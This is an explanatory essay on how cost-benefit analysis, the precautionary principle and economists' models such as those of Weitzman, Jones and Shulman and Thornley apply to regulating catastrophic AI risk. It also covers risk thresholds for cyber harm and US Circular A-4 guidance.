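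The size of the loss matters so much that supporters of an expensive rule have to argue that events far above the statutory threshold are possible, not just events slightly above it. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $1 trillion loss is equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

The share of risk removed matters as much as the probability, though people argue about it less. If the rule removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, it would break even at an annual catastrophe probability of 5% instead of 0.5%. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can therefore, without contradiction, oppose a rule because it would remove too little of the risk.

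### When nobody can give a probability

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, suggested ways to use such calculations without an exact probability in *Catastrophe* (2004). One is to work out the probability implied by what a government already spends. If it spends $100 million a year on precautions that remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, it is acting as if the yearly probability of that loss were about 0.1%. Officials who believe the probability is much higher should spend more.

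Another approach is to find the costs at which every plausible estimate of the probability gives the same answer. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly probability run from 0.1% to 2%. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth between $100 million and $2 billion a year. A rule that does this is worth adopting on every estimate if it costs less than $100 million, and on none if it costs more than $2 billion. The $500 million rule falls in between, so officials would have to decide which experts to believe. To use this method, officials need a rough figure for the loss, some idea of how well the rule works, and upper and lower limits for the probability that most people would accept as reasonable.

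If even those limits are missing, officials might turn to the *precautionary principle*. Under its mild form, which governments endorsed at the 1992 Rio summit, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger forms require precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, or require its promoters to prove it is safe.

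Cass Sunstein rejects the strong forms of the precautionary principle but makes an exception for catastrophes. Under the "anti-catastrophe principle" in his *Laws of Fear* (2005), regulators who cannot assign probabilities to potentially catastrophic risks may follow *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that they should consider the costs of doing so and prefer the cheapest effective precautions.

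Maximin ignores probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them but can lead to absurd choices when people do. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city if taking it required a flight, because the plane might crash. John Rawls had defended maximin only for cases where people cannot rely on probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face intolerable results from the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle, adding that the threat must be realistic.

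AI meets the first condition better than the second. Many people care a great deal about the medicines and higher incomes that AI might bring, so they would be giving up something important for safety.

Strict maximin also cannot support the invented rule. The rule makes a catastrophe less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome includes a $1 trillion loss either way, and the rule adds $500 million in costs. Maximin favours measures that rule out the worst outcome or make it less severe. It might support a ban on a type of model, but not testing that catches some dangerous models and misses others.

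The economist Martin Weitzman instead kept probabilities and showed, in a 2009 "dismal theorem" developed in work on climate change, that extremely unlikely outcomes can dominate the result. In a simplified version, each halving of what people can consume makes an outcome twice as bad and half as likely. Losing half of all consumption, then three-quarters, then seven-eighths, each adds the same amount to the expected harm. Because the series never ends, the total is infinite, and no finite price for preventing it would be too high. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the last, the added amounts would shrink and the total would be finite.

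Weitzman's result depends on two conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes must fall slowly as they get worse (a "fat tail"), which he thought was likely when scientists have too little data to know how a system behaves. The harm must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, another economist, challenged the second condition because people accept small risks of death for modest benefits whenever they drive to work. Weitzman recognised that capping the loss would make the answer finite but heavily dependent on the size of the cap. His theorem is a good reason to include the worst outcomes in an estimate, but it does not determine how much an official should spend. It supports a particular rule only if that rule makes those outcomes less likely.

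### Catastrophes on both sides

Precautions can create dangers. A rule that restricts AI models for biology might hinder a terrorist but also slow the design of a vaccine during a natural epidemic. Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it forbids both acting and failing to act in such cases. Maximin also fails to guide the choice if the worst outcome is equally bad either way.

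The break-even formula can account for a rule that lowers one danger but raises another, if officials count both. At its break-even point, the invented rule lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by one in 2,000, which is worth $500 million and equals the rule's cost. If the rule also raised the yearly chance of an equally large loss from natural disease by one in 4,000, its net benefit would be only $250 million, less than its cost.

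Delay can also do harm even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose the rule postpones by one month a treatment that would save 600 lives a year. The delay would lead to 50 deaths. At $10 million per life, that adds $500 million, which doubles the rule's cost and raises its break-even probability to 1%.

The economist Charles Jones examined an extreme version of this trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He stresses that he made up the risk figures to illustrate the problem. In his model, society should keep using AI as long as

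yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. At a 1% risk, the left side is 1% times six, or 6%, which is below 10%, so society should continue. It should stop once people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

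How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, society should use AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction and a 55-fold increase in wealth if it survives. If it loses value faster, at a rate economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction and a 57% rise in consumption. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side of the formula is 12% from the start, and society should not use AI at all.

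The result changes if AI greatly reduces deaths from disease. Jones finds that large risks can then be worth taking, because extra years of life remain valuable to people who are already rich, while extra income is worth less to them. This is a serious argument against stopping AI altogether, but it is much weaker against a rule that makes AI safer without much delay, because such a rule would preserve most of the medical benefits.

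### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

A calculation based on expected loss can also support rules that are too expensive. Suppose someone counts a trillion people who might live in the future and values each life at $10 million. Extinction would then cost $10 quintillion (10<sup>19</sup> dollars), and reducing its probability by one in a billion would be worth $10 billion. Nobody could check such a small reduction, so advocates could justify almost any expense by claiming one.

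In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar objection to *longtermism*, the view that people should be particularly concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes. Longtermists commonly argue that the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that followed this view would have to impose extreme burdens on people now for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this.

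They think that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophe, even if future generations count for nothing. Their example is a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. The calculation has five steps:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the programme lowers its probability over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
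2. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an expected 181,500 lives.
4. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and its value falls by 7% a year until then, it is worth $646 billion today.

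The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider cautious. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, which is worth roughly $517 billion. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

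The first step is the most doubtful. Shulman and Thornley take their estimates of the danger mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures for the three kinds of disaster imply a risk of about 1.85% over a decade. Removing 0.1 percentage points of that risk seems modest, but they support the figure mainly by asking readers to agree that it is plausible. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it removes about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error but not much.

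The result is also weak evidence about AI alone. Of the roughly $320 billion in their cost breakdown, pandemic precautions take about $300 billion and AI safety and governance at most $10 billion. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 65,000. But it covers research and policy development, not what companies would lose if a law made them delay a model.

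Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument for the pandemic measures, one that doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented event. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, so officials have at least a short record to use. Protection against the worst pandemics is then an added benefit. An AI rule could be supported in the same way if it prevented enough ordinary cybercrime.

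Counting only people alive today also limits what tiny probabilities can justify. At $11.8 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $3.9 quadrillion. Reducing the chance of losing them all by one in a billion is therefore worth about $3.9 million, which might justify a small research project but not a costly requirement on an industry. Shulman and Thornley would still let governments fund projects that mostly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, if today's public were willing to pay for them.

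### Jones's estimates for AI

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and calculates what share of national income people should spend to make it safer. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly US income per head of about $85,000.

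How much people should spend also depends on whether spending reduces the risk. His baseline case assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's income would remove half of the removable part. He gives no value to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%.

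The table shows how the answer moves when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
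| Future people count too, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Spending nothing can also be best. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

effectiveness × years of spending × value of the removable risk < 1

In the baseline, a year's income removes half of the removable risk, people spend for ten years, and avoiding the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of income. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing, even though the danger would be the same.

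Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year in the US, in about two-thirds of the simulations, and zero in one-third. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview with Stanford's business school, he said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

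These figures are better evidence that some spending is worthwhile than that any particular amount is right. The 8.1% figure averages the best spending levels across different hypothetical scenarios, and it is not necessarily the right amount for someone who does not know which scenario is real. The right amount depends heavily on how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes, which nobody has measured. A legislator also cannot use the average to defend a specific duty, because a badly designed audit could cost far less than 1% of GDP and still be a waste.

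*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, also gives a high estimate. It concludes that even at the low end of experts' estimates of the danger, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI. But that figure is for removing the risk completely and forever, which no known rule can do, so it is an upper limit on what a rule might be worth.

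### Setting limits on risk in advance

A government can also decide beforehand how much risk is too much, so that officials don't have to repeat the calculation for every model. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be considered intolerable if its yearly chance was above one in 5,000. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses almost the same number of deaths but sets no limit on probability.

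At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The thresholds they published are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what a model can do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose translating such thresholds into a common measure:

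expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and adjust it for how freely people can use the model. A model that anyone can download gets a higher figure than the same model behind identity checks.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cyberattacks cause about $500 billion in global damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if the public could use it. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the amount in California's law, the developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. They present these figures as illustrations because they chose many of the inputs themselves. They also left out the help AI gives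 defenders.

The comparison with California's law is loose because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up a year of mostly small ones. They acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a rough benchmark. About 73% of their $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the remaining $18 billion or so is also a yearly total. A regulator who adopted their measure could therefore impose catastrophe-level safeguards on a model because it made ordinary fraud more common. That might be good policy, but preventing fraud would be the reason for it.

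Anterola and colleagues would base the trigger for extra safeguards on a test of the model, not on the dollar figures. Testers would give a model a fixed computing budget and ask it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The safeguards would apply once the model's success rate was distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. To guard against a lucky result, they use a statistical lower bound on the success rate, but their formula puts that bound above zero after a single success, so one lucky attempt would still trigger the safeguards.

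They did not set a limit for biological weapons because they had too little evidence. An attacker has to complete several stages, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and the chance of overall success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a model raises the chance of planning an attack correctly from 20% to 80%, but the attacker has only a one-in-1,000 chance of completing the laboratory work and release. The overall chance quadruples but is still small, rising from 0.02% to 0.08%. Most existing tests measure how much AI helps with the early stages, where information matters most, and researchers have no agreed test for the later ones.

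### What US guidance tells agencies to do

American agencies follow guidance called Circular A-4 when they compare a rule's costs and benefits. The White House budget office issued it in 2003 and replaced it in 2023. In an executive order, the White House (2025) told the office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the old one. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) supports updating the guidance, with some caveats. He was one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government.

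The change matters for catastrophic risk partly because of discounting, which gives less weight to benefits that come later. Under the 2003 version, agencies use yearly rates of 3% and 7%, while the main rate in the 2023 version was 2%. Preventing a $1 trillion loss 50 years from now is worth about $370 billion today at 2% but only $34 billion at 7%. If the loss is ten years away, the difference is much smaller, about $820 billion compared with $510 billion. An agency worried about the next few generations of AI models would therefore lose less from the change than one worried about the distant future.

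Under the 2003 circular, if a rule has benefits that are likely to be important but cannot be quantified, the agency should carry out a break-even analysis to find how large they would have to be to cover the rule's costs. The Department of Homeland Security has often done this for rules against terrorism, where it also lacks a reliable probability of an attack. An agency regulating AI could do the same and explain why it believes the risk is above the break-even point.

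For rules with yearly economic effects of $1 billion or more, the circular also calls for a formal probabilistic analysis of the uncertainties. That would be hard for an AI catastrophe, because experts' estimates differ so widely. The hypothetical $500 million rule might be exempt from this requirement, but a strict licensing scheme probably would not be.

A federal AI rule would face another hurdle, whatever its benefits, because the 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The order's exemption for regulations on national and homeland security might cover some rules against weapons or cyberattacks. Neither the order nor the circular binds Congress or the states, so California could pass SB 53 without calculating a break-even probability.
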